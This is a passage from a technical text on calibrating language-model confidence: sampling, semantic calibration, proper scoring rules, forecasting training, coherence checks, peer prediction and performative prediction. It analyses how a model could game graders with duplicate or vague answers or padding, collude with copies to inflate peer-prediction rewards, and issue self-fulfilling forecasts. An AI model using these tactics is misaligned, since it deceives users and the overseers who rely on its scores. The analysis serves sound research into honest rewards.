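Sampling also adds noise. With 50 samples, a true share of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.07. The largest group tends to look larger than it is. If five answers each have a 0.2 chance, the most frequent one will make up about 27% of 50 samples on average. This noise lowers the expected quadratic score by at most 1 divided by the number of samples, or 0.02 for 50 samples. It matters much more for the log score, since an answer with a 1% chance is missing from 50 samples about 60% of the time.

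More samples may not find the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates and scored them all with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never sampled it. So a probability estimated from samples can be 0 even when the model's internal state contains evidence for the answer. These are small models from 2024, and the share may differ for larger ones.

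**Asking for a list.** The developer can ask the model for several candidate answers with probabilities. This takes only one reply, and the model can reason once and then weigh the alternatives. But as with any confidence a model states, the probabilities may not match how often it would give each answer or how often each would be right. When models in the SimpleQA experiment described earlier had to give three candidates whose probabilities added up to 1, they were much less overconfident, but all five models listed there still scored below zero.

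A model also sometimes needs to leave probability unassigned. Damani and colleagues give an example in which their RLCR model was asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. Its reply gave a wrong name, described the person as not well known in the field, and stated 25% confidence. The model trained only for correctness gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. Under the quadratic score, these answers score −0.0625 and −1, so both models would have done better with an empty list, which scores 0.

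| Method | Cost per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up token probabilities | One short calculation per wording | Misses unlisted wordings; fails after reasoning |
| Sampling and grouping | Often 50 or more answers, plus the grouping | Noisy; gives 0 to answers never sampled |
| Asking for a list | One reply | Numbers may not match the model's behavior or accuracy |

A developer can combine the first two methods by sampling to find the wordings and then adding up their exact probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tracked how much probability their samples covered. For questions about authors, the last 200 of 1,000 samples from Mistral 7B added only 0.003, so the samples had found nearly all the wordings the model was likely to use. Jo combined the methods with 100 samples per question and then rescaled the groups' probabilities to add up to 1. A developer who does this should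 also report the total before rescaling, to show how much probability the samples missed.

### Mistakes in grouping and grading

All three methods need a way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Comparing the text is not enough, because a correct answer can be worded differently from the reference. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, no sample matched the reference answer exactly for 64% of the questions, but all the samples were wrong for only 56%. The difference suggests that for several percent of the questions the models gave a correct answer only in different words. Researchers therefore usually ask another language model to judge.

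Grouping mistakes can change which answer comes first. Suppose 50 samples contain "Seattle" 16 times, "Seattle, WA" 12 times and "Tacoma" 22 times. The model's answer is Tacoma with 44% confidence if the judge keeps the first two apart, but Seattle with 56% if it merges them. A judge can also merge answers that are different. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tells its judge to shorten a place name to its most precise part, so that "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle". The same rule would shorten both "Springfield, Illinois" and "Springfield, Missouri" to "Springfield", although they are different cities.

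If a developer uses the judge's decisions as a reward, the model learns to state the chance that the judge will accept an answer. Suppose the judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. An answer with a 0.9 chance of being right has a 0.857 chance of being accepted, and an answer with a 0.1 chance of being right has a 0.113 chance of being accepted. These errors are small, but training can also push the model toward answers on which the judge is unreliable.

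Under the quadratic score, a model can do this in two obvious ways. If it lists "Paris" and "the city of Paris" at 0.6 each and the grader credits both, the expected score doubles from 0.36 to 0.72. The grader can prevent this by crediting at most one entry, so that the second only adds to the penalty. The model can also give vague answers. A single entry reading "Paris or Lyon, 0.85" has an expected score of 0.7225 if the grader accepts it, compared with 0.4225 for listing the two cities separately. The grader therefore has to reject answers less specific than the question requires.

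### Semantic entropy

After grouping the samples by meaning, a developer can measure how much they disagree using semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues popularized in *Nature* in 2024. It is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is the share of samples in each group. It is 0 if every sample has the same meaning and 0.94 if 60% say Paris, 25% Lyon and 15% Marseille. Without grouping, splitting the Paris answers evenly between "Paris" and "It's Paris" would raise the figure to 1.35, although the model is no less certain about the city.

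Semantic entropy is useful for finding doubtful answers, but it isn't a probability, so it has to be converted into one before it can be calibrated. It also can't reveal consistent mistakes, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in all 50 samples has a semantic entropy of 0.

### Semantic calibration

The share of samples in the largest group is a probability, so an auditor can check its calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* calls this share semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the largest group contains 70% of the samples, that group's answer is right 70% of the time.

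The study ran more than 650 evaluations, testing more than 40 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four question sets and drawing 50 answers to each question. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and OpenMathInstruct contains mostly competition problems. The models had to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets only, by writing out their reasoning first (chain of thought).

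| Model and style of reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only, word or sentence | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Pretrained only, with reasoning | Underconfident on both mathematics sets |
| Instruction-tuned, word or sentence | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, with reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Among the pretrained models that answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. So a small model can be wrong much more often than a large one and still give a good indication of how often it is wrong.

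As in the multiple-choice tests described earlier, a low calibration error on an easy question set may reflect only high accuracy. A model that always gives the same answer in all 50 samples of a question has a confidence of 100%, so its calibration error equals its error rate.

The underconfidence with reasoning comes from how the answers are counted. On GSM8K, the most common answer was right almost every time but often had only a modest lead. If 30 of 50 lines of reasoning reach the correct number and the other 20 make different mistakes, the confidence is 60%, although the chosen answer is nearly certain to be right. An auditor can correct a consistent bias like this by relabelling the confidences.

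The study measured calibration error with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05 instead of the width SmoothECE normally sets automatically. Under the bound it cites, the distance from calibration could exceed the reported error by up to 0.05. The results are also for answers sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes likely words more likely, so it would probably raise the confidences too.

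### Why pretraining might produce it

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, and the log loss is not defined in terms of meanings. The explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the argument that a simple adjustment would lower a miscalibrated classifier's loss. If a model is overconfident about its largest groups of answers, reducing the probability of every wording in them and rescaling the rest would lower its log loss. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given grouping of answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. This holds for any grouping, whether by meaning or by something arbitrary such as the first letter.

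The other two steps are less certain. The paper assumes that pretraining makes every such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. It then argues that the adjustment is easy when the model can predict, before it starts to write, how likely its answer is to have each meaning.

For example, to reduce the probability of answering Paris from 0.7 to 0.6, the model has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. It must multiply the probability of starting with "Paris" by 0.86 and the probability of starting with "Lyon" by 1.33. If 70% of the answers that start with "The" go on to name Paris, the probability of "The" should stay the same, and the model has to make the change at a later word. It therefore needs to estimate at every point how likely its answer is to end in Paris. This may be easy for a trivia question, but in a long calculation the model usually can't know its final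 answer until it has done the work, so the theory does not predict calibration with chain of thought.

The researchers tested this on GSM8K with five pretrained Qwen2.5 models and all three styles of reply. They trained a small add-on to each model to state the model's own answer immediately, right or wrong. Models whose answers were easy to predict were well calibrated. The poorly calibrated models were those that reasoned first and the smallest model when it replied in sentences. Because the test needs no answer key, a developer could use it to look for likely miscalibration on unmarked questions. But the evidence comes from only 15 combinations of model and style, all from one model family and one question set.

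Like the argument about classifiers, the theory covers only training with a proper loss. It also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. The paper predicts that models will be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, for example, because it asks about common misconceptions that the training text may repeat.

Semantic calibration is a kind of confidence calibration, so it covers only the most likely answer. If a pretrained model gives Paris 0.6 and Lyon 0.25, the findings support the 0.6 but don't cover the 0.25. The paper argues that pretraining can't be expected to calibrate every probability in the distribution. A developer who wants to show users a list of candidates should therefore check the lower entries separately.

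### Training on several answers at once

When a question has many acceptable answers and the developer knows how common each one is, ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model the whole distribution. Jo did this with the *Family Feud* questions. In the survey, 49 of the 100 people said they read magazines and 43 said newspapers. The loss compared the model's probability for each token with the share of respondents whose answers continued that way. Jo gave extra weight to the first token, which largely determines the rest of the answer. The extra weight doesn't change the best solution, because the log loss at each token is lowest at the true shares whatever its weight.

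Jo trained on 10% of the 8,714 questions and tested on 80%. The measure was total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

| | Before training | After training, new questions | After training, training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | about 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Questions with no answer in common | about 30% | 20% | 10% |

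The trained model improved only slightly on new questions and became somewhat worse at creative writing. The result comes from a workshop paper on a one-billion-parameter model, so it mainly shows that the method works in principle. The model was also trained to match the spread of people's opinions. A factual question has one right answer and no known distribution to copy, so a model has to learn its probabilities from whether its answers are right or wrong.

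Reinforcement learning with the quadratic score would do this. The model would write a list, a judge would find the entry that matches the known answer, and the score would be the reward. Damani and colleagues consider it generally impractical to list and score every possible answer, especially for models that reason at length, but a short list avoids most of that work. The score gives only a weak incentive to include unlikely answers, since an honest entry with a 5% chance adds 0.0025 to the expected reward. The model would probably learn to list the two or three leading candidates and ignore the others. That may be enough for a trivia question, but a doctor might want to know about a dangerous disease with a 5% chance, so the developer would have to give such entries more weight.

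Damani and colleagues sampled many replies from the trained RLCR model and took a vote among their answers, weighting each reply by its stated confidence. Averaged over seven question sets, this was more accurate than an unweighted vote or choosing the reply with the highest confidence. The average confidence in each distinct answer can also serve as its probability, but these probabilities would need recalibration on unfamiliar questions, where they often summed to more than 1.

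The quadratic score suits open-ended forecasts. The comparison of five scoring rules described earlier used yes/no questions, such as whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff. The model can tell from such a question that Ventura is a serious candidate. Asking "Who will be the next president of Portugal?" a year earlier, before the candidates are known, would also test whether the model can name the possible winners. Its list would then often omit the actual winner, and the quadratic score can handle this without knowing how many candidates there might have been.

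## Scoring long answers and questions without an answer key

The methods so far score answers that somebody can mark as right or wrong. A case report or a biography contains many claims, and no single probability fits them all. Other questions have answers that nobody will know for years, if ever. In both situations the developer has to find something else to apply a proper score to.

### Scoring what a reader can forecast

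Band and colleagues score the forecasts that a reader makes after reading the text. The reader sees a paragraph, then a question about its topic, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's probabilities are calibrated. If the model writes "I am fairly sure" when it has a 70% chance of being right, it is calibrated for a reader who takes the phrase to mean 70%, but not for one who takes it to mean 90%.

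Training has three steps:

1. A language model turns a trivia question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph, for instance about the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel.
2. The model being trained writes many paragraphs for each request. Another language model summarizes them in one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name one book, the summary gives it 90%. The developer fine-tunes the model on these summaries.
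3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a paragraph and a simulated reader uses it to answer the original question. The reward is the log of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

The simulated reader consists of two trained networks, one that extracts the candidate answers from the paragraph and one that gives each a probability. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so a paragraph could raise its score by overstating its confidence in every answer. If it gave 90% to each of three rival answers, it would score ln 0.9 = −0.11 whichever was right, while an honest third for each would score −1.10. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of more than 1 point for each unit by which the total misses 1. The three answers at 90% add up to 2.7, which is 1.7 too high, so that paragraph now scores below −1.8.

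They compared the result with a copy of the same model trained, also by reinforcement learning, only to include the correct answer. SciQ contains science exam questions and BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and neither dataset appeared in training. The last row gives figures for separate claims in biographies of 500 people.

| Test and reader | Trained for correctness: accuracy | ECE | Linguistic calibration: accuracy | ECE |
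|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% | 0.367 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| SciQ, simulated reader | 56.1% | 0.439 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ, simulated reader | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Biographies, by claim | 39.9% | 0.601 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

The close match between simulated and human readers on TriviaQA is the most useful result for a developer, because it means that training didn't need human readers. The comparison with the other model is less impressive than it looks. In every row, that model's calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, as happens when readers treat every statement as certain. A notice above each paragraph that such answers are right 63% of the time would have brought the error on TriviaQA close to zero. Band and colleagues recognize this problem, and their reliability diagrams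 show that the trained model uses a wide range of confidences. But they give no proper score for the test questions, because the log score becomes infinite when a reader gives the right answer a probability of 0. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the confidences help beyond the overall accuracy.

Much of the improvement also came before reinforcement learning with the proper score began. After fine-tuning on the summaries, the calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.166, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.108. On the biographies, reinforcement learning lowered it from 0.301 to 0.266.

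The reward depends only on the question that the reader has to answer. If the paragraph omits the answer, the reader gives the correct answer almost no probability and the reward is very low. But padding and false claims that have no bearing on the question don't lower the reward. In these experiments the request also contains the question, so the model knows what the reader will need, whereas the writer of a case report doesn't. Band and colleagues suggest collecting questions that better represent the decisions people face, and the quality of those questions limits the quality of the reward.

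### One confidence for each claim

A more direct method splits the text into claims and checks the confidence of each. Band and colleagues evaluated the biographies this way, using a language model to divide each one into single claims, discard opinions, and check the rest against Wikipedia. The model copied any percentage given in the text. If the text expressed confidence in words, the model chose a probability with the help of a list, taken from a study of people, of the probabilities such phrases convey.

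This works as an audit but makes a poor reward. Suppose each claim scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared error of its stated probability. An honest claim with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of p². Adding up the scores rewards padding, because ten facts with a 95% chance of being right total 9.03, and restating one of them in other words adds another 0.90. Averaging the scores rewards leaving out doubtful claims, because those ten facts average 0.90, and adding a useful claim with a 50% chance lowers the average to 0.84.

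Both also reward vague claims, as the quadratic score can for short answers, because such claims are more likely to be right. On biographies, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the model trained for correctness, even before reinforcement learning, and Band and colleagues attribute this to its higher proportion of less precise claims. The 46.8% in the table is therefore partly a result of vague claims.

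Researchers on information elicitation, who study how to pay people for honest reports, have proposed textual scoring rules that deal with omissions more directly but need a trusted reference text. A language model lists the points the reference makes or denies, then reads the new text for its position on each point, and a proper score compares the two. If the text doesn't mention a point, the rule can score the text as though it had stated the base rate. Suppose 30% of patients with certain symptoms have an infection, and this patient does. A report that leaves out the infection then has a Brier score of 0.49 on that point, against 0.04 for a report that gives it 80%. Padding doesn't improve the score because it doesn't correspond to any point on the list, but for the same reason the rule gives no credit for a true and important claim that the reference lacks.

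### Confidence in the conclusion of a long answer

Müller and colleagues avoid the problem of many claims by scoring only the conclusion. Their benchmark contains 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of questions, mostly in science. The responses average from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. For the long answers they compared four sources of confidence:

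- the probability that the model states when asked afterwards;
- the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true or false;
- a product of token probabilities, adjusted to count only alternatives that would change the meaning;
- the share of ten sampled responses that reach the same conclusion.

Only the last was well calibrated. This extends the finding on semantic calibration from short answers to conclusions that take pages of working, although the method uses ten times as much compute.

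Müller and colleagues summarize each method by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This correlation would be perfect even if every confidence were 20 points too low, so their result is compatible with the earlier finding that instruction-tuned models are underconfident on school mathematics when they reason first. For multiple-choice questions, the model also judged each of the four options separately. A model that rejected every option would be right on three judgments out of four, so high agreement and high accuracy are easier to reach than on a single open question.

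The benchmark grades only the final answer, so a derivation with two errors that cancel out counts as correct, and one that is sound until a slip in the last line counts as wrong. Müller and colleagues left out methods that give a confidence to each claim because they needed one number per response. Their results therefore don't show whether the steps of a long scientific answer deserve the confidence the model expresses in them.

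| Method | What it scores | What doesn't affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's forecasts | Answers to chosen questions | False or irrelevant claims that no question concerns |
| Confidence per claim | Each claim in the text | Omissions, relevance and, usually, vagueness |
| Textual scoring rule | Points in a reference text | Anything the reference lacks |
| Agreement on the conclusion | The final answer | Errors in the reasoning |

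### Letting time supply the answer

Some questions have no answer key yet but will have one later. A developer could ask a model today whether a law will pass by December, then score the forecast once the outcome is known. But training requires thousands of such scores and can't pause for months between steps.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a model to forecast events that have already happened but whose outcomes are hidden from it. Their program fixes a cutoff date and writes yes/no questions about later events, using only news published before that date so that the questions don't give away their answers. The model sees only the earlier news and states a probability. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the later news and decides what happened without seeing the forecast, so the forecast can't influence its verdict. The reward is the log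 score. All the training events took place after the model's original training data ended, because otherwise it might remember them.

They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions with cutoffs up to January 2025. They then tested its forecasts from February 2025 onwards on 500 new questions from the same program and 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

| | Metaculus: Brier | ECE | Program's questions: Brier | ECE |
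|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The untrained model was hardly better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. After training, it beat a model of the same generation with seven times as many parameters. Sampling more forecasts from the untrained model didn't have the same effect, so the gain comes from training on the outcomes.

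It is less clear how much of the gain comes from knowledge about particular events. In the larger set that Turtel and colleagues later built by the same procedure, always stating the base rate scored 0.204. If the base rate of the 500 questions was similar, the trained model's 0.198 is only slightly better, and most of its improvement would come from learning that the events in such questions usually don't happen. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence, since the model never trained on questions from that source. Everyone who wrote *Future-as-Label* works for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the platform that generated the data, but they have published the data and trained model, so others can check.

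The method assumes that publication dates are right and that later news settles the question. Its program discards events whose outcome is unclear, so the model isn't trained on them. The questions also resolved within days or weeks, so this kind of data can't show whether a model that learns to forecast next month's central bank decision is also calibrated about the climate in 2060.

### Checking a model's answers against each other

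Even for distant events, an auditor can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit together. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that puts the chance that a claim is supported at 0.7 and the chance that it isn't at 0.6. Exactly one of these is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, not 1.3.

The auditor can improve this pair without knowing the truth. Lowering both numbers by 0.15 gives 0.55 and 0.45.

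| | Claim is supported | Claim is not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Total Brier score of 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| Total Brier score of 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.41 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.61 |

The corrected pair scores 0.045 better in either case. Under a strictly proper score, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens.

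Coherent probabilities can still be useless. A model that always gives a probability of 0.5 passes the check, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but it gives the user no information. Its total Brier score for the pair is 0.50. If 90% of such claims are supported, the incoherent model averages 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.47, so it forecasts better even though it fails the check.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore use ten checks. They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For a claim given a and its negation given b, this is

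−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is about 0.10 for 0.7 and 0.6, and 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6. They count anything above 0.01 as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the negation checks.

A model that always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the three in which probabilities have to multiply or add up to something other than 1. For example, the chance that a candidate wins the nomination, times the chance that the candidate wins the election given the nomination, should equal the chance of both, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On questions generated from news articles, violations of these three checks tracked the models' actual Brier scores most closely, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.75. The correlation for the negation check was −0.36, so an auditor with a limited budget should start with conditional probabilities.

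A model that passes all ten checks can still be entirely wrong. It could invent one future, give 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else, and never contradict itself. The correlations between coherence and accuracy come from a small group of models, and arise partly because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

Training for coherence is therefore risky. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. This may be partly because the guaranteed gain applies only to the total. In the example above, moving the claim's own probability from 0.7 to 0.55 makes that forecast worse if the claim is supported.

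Li and colleagues applied similar checks to newer systems in September 2026. They compared Jev, a system from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. The probabilities of a label and its negation should sum to 1. On average, the sum was off by 0.064 for Jev. For Qwen, it was off by 0.293 when they read the probability from the model's first token and by 0.122 when the model wrote a number. The same model can therefore look very incoherent or fairly coherent depending on how the auditor gets the probability. Judged by its first token, Qwen answered "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

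Coherence checks can also reveal miscalibration without an answer key. Since exactly one of three labels applies, the average probability for "the label is X" over all three must be 1/3. Jev's average was 0.380, so its probabilities for such questions were too high on average, whatever the right labels are. But a system that always gave 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to its negation would pass every check in the study. Li and colleagues therefore had to use the labels to find out whether the systems knew anything about the items. Jev gave its highest probability to the right label in 63.8% of cases and Qwen in 56.3%.

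### Paying for agreement beyond what is expected

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described in 2005, replaces the answer key with the answers of others. Rewarding plain agreement would encourage everyone to give the most popular answer. Peer prediction instead pays a model according to how much its answer helps to predict another model's answer:

score = ln(probability of the other answer, given this one) − ln(probability of the other answer beforehand).

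An "expert", which can be a third model, supplies both probabilities, and a log score gives it a reason to state them honestly.

Suppose two models answer yes/no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and "yes" is correct for half the questions. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Before seeing any answer, the expert assigns "yes" a probability of 0.5. After seeing one model's answer, it assigns a probability of 0.68 to the other model giving the same answer. Agreement therefore scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 and disagreement scores ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45. If the other model is honest, the average scores are as follows.

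| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gives the answer it believes | 0.07 |
| Answers "yes" to everything | −0.07 |
| Gives the opposite of what it believes | −0.21 |

Honesty pays best, and nobody had to know a single right answer.

The expert has to know how answers are related. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets this information from the respondents, who give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores higher when it is more common than people predicted. Suppose respondents are asked whether Sydney is Australia's capital. The 60% who answer "yes" expect 90% to agree with them. The other 40% know that it isn't, but expect 70% to answer "yes". The geometric mean of the predicted shares for "no" is about 16% and the actual share is 40%, so "no" scores ln(0.40/0.16), or about 0.9. "Yes" scores about −0.3 because it is less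 common than predicted. The minority scores higher because it knows about the majority's error. A separate log score rewards accurate predictions of the others' answers. The guarantee of honesty assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think.

Both methods fail when models coordinate. In the yes/no example, suppose both models answer "yes" whenever the question has an even number of words. They always agree, so each scores 0.31 per question, more than four times the honest average. If the expert notices that they always agree but doesn't discover the rule, it raises its predicted probability of a match from 0.68 towards 1, and the score rises towards ln 2, about 0.69. Copies of one model trained on the same reward might arrive at such a rule without communicating.

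Models that unintentionally make the same mistake cause a similar problem. Suppose two models learned the same myth from their training text, and a third answers a question about it correctly. The first two score 0.31 against each other, while the third scores −0.45 against each of them. Training on this score would teach the third model to repeat the myth. An expert with information about the myth could avoid this, since a correct answer would then also help it predict the others' mistake, but such an expert would already have much of the knowledge the developer hoped to gain.

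In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer prediction on language models. They prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by deviating alone, and that no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. "Honest" here means reporting the answer the model arrived at, whether or not it is true. The proof assumes that all models and experts share beliefs about how answers are distributed. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and show that it is approximately unnecessary when the pool of models is large and varied. The theorems don't cover collusion, which Qiu and colleagues leave to further research.

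In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests, a direct judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Peer prediction took 20 to 80 hours of GPU time for about 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a direct judge.

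The training experiment's conditions favored the method. Its four participants were copies of one model, and only one was instructed to deceive, so most answers were honest and the lies stood out. Copies also share their sincere errors, which the score can't detect. Consistent with this, the same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not first been trained to deceive. Peer prediction could bring a deceptive model back to what its honest copies believe, but it didn't teach the model much that those copies didn't know.

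The score also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model that answers "yes" gets the same score whether it is 55% or 99% sure. The proper score rewards only the expert's probabilities, which are about what another model will answer. A developer who wants calibrated confidence on questions without an answer key still has to check calibration on questions that have one.

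## When an answer changes the outcome it predicts

The forecasting models that Turtel and colleagues trained predicted events that had already happened, so their forecasts couldn't change the outcomes. Publishing forecasts of future events may change those events. A forecast of high inflation can make people buy sooner, which raises prices, and a forecast that one candidate is almost certain to win can keep that candidate's supporters at home. Researchers call this performative prediction.

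The usual guarantee for proper scoring rules does not cover answers that change the outcomes they predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy (1956) explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

### The best report can be false

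Suppose a model forecasts whether a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who read the forecast fill up early, so publishing a probability p makes the actual chance of a shortage 0.2 + 0.5p. The only forecast that is accurate once published is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Such a forecast is called self-consistent, or a fixed point.

If a model reports probability p for an event whose actual chance is f, the expected Brier score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f), as in the introduction. A weather forecaster's report changes only the first term, but here f depends on p, so the model's report changes both terms.

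| Announced p | Actual chance f | Error, (p − f)² | Unpredictability, f(1 − f) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The total is 0.2 + 0.1p, so the model scores best by reporting p = 0, even though the chance of a shortage is then 0.2. This report adds 0.04 to the total through its error but removes 0.08 by making the shortage more predictable. Under the log score, which gives an infinite penalty if an event forecast at 0 happens, the best report is about 0.18, and the chance of a shortage is then 0.29.

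A model can also do harm with an accurate forecast. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of a run if the model announces a probability below one half and a 95% chance if it announces anything higher, because depositors then rush to withdraw. A forecast of either 30% or 95% would be accurate once announced. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.0475, and lower is better, so the model scores best by announcing 95%, which makes a run much more likely. Its forecasts would be calibrated, so a calibration audit would not reveal the problem.

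Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smoother version in which 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent forecasts. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so among accurate forecasts the model has no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. The best expected score, 0.054, comes from reporting 100%, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6%.

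### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a report influences the outcome it predicts, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 almost never equals the probability of the outcome once the report is given. This holds for a broad class of randomly drawn influences and any smooth strictly proper rule. The size of the error depends on the strength of the influence and the shape of the rule.

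For two outcomes, one equation contains both. Let s be the influence, the change in the event's chance per unit change in the report, which is 0.5 for the petrol forecast. Let G be Savage's curve, the expected score of an honest report when higher is better. By the tangent construction, the expected score of any report is G(p) + G′(p)(f − p). Its slope is G″(p)(f − p) + sG′(p), and setting this to zero gives

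p − f = s × G′(p)/G″(p).

For the Brier score the ratio is p − 0.5, so the error is at most half the influence. If announcing a probability 10 points higher raises the event's chance by 2 points, the influence is 0.2 and the best report is at most 10 points from the event's actual chance. This limit also holds when the best report is 0 or 1. In the petrol example the error is 0.2 and the limit is 0.25. For the log score, the limit is about 0.22 times the influence.

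The equation also shows that the error shrinks if the curve's curvature is everywhere large compared with its slope. If G(p) = e^(kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/k at every report. With k = 50, the best petrol forecast is 0.42 and the actual chance is 0.41. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for two outcomes and any known limit on the influence, rules of this kind can make the error as small as the developer likes.

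The disadvantage is very uneven stakes. With k = 50, a small error is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily at a report of 2/3 as at a report of 1/2, so a model would learn little about probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this defect. The rule also still rewards some accurate forecasts more than others. Because e^(kp) rises with p, the highest self-consistent forecast scores best. In the three-forecast bank example, that is the 90% chance of a run. Using e^(−kp) instead makes the lowest one score best, so the developer has to know in advance which outcome is bad.

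No rule can offer this guarantee for three or more outcomes. Forecasts of three outcomes fill a triangle, and G has contour lines on it along which an honest forecaster's expected score stays the same. If moving the report along a contour line shifts the actual probabilities towards outcomes that score higher, a false report can beat every accurate one. With two outcomes, forecasts lie on a line, so there are no contour lines to move along. The theorem still allows useful rules, because its lower bound on the error is only about 0.013 times the influence when the influence is weak. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influences, the highest-scoring report under the Brier score was on average a distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities.

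### Training that exploits the effect and training that ignores it

These results describe a forecaster that accounts for the effects of its report, and the report that scores best for such a forecaster is called performatively optimal. A report is performatively stable if, given the chances it produces, no other report would score better. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the self-consistent ones. For the petrol forecast, 0 is optimal and 0.4 is stable.

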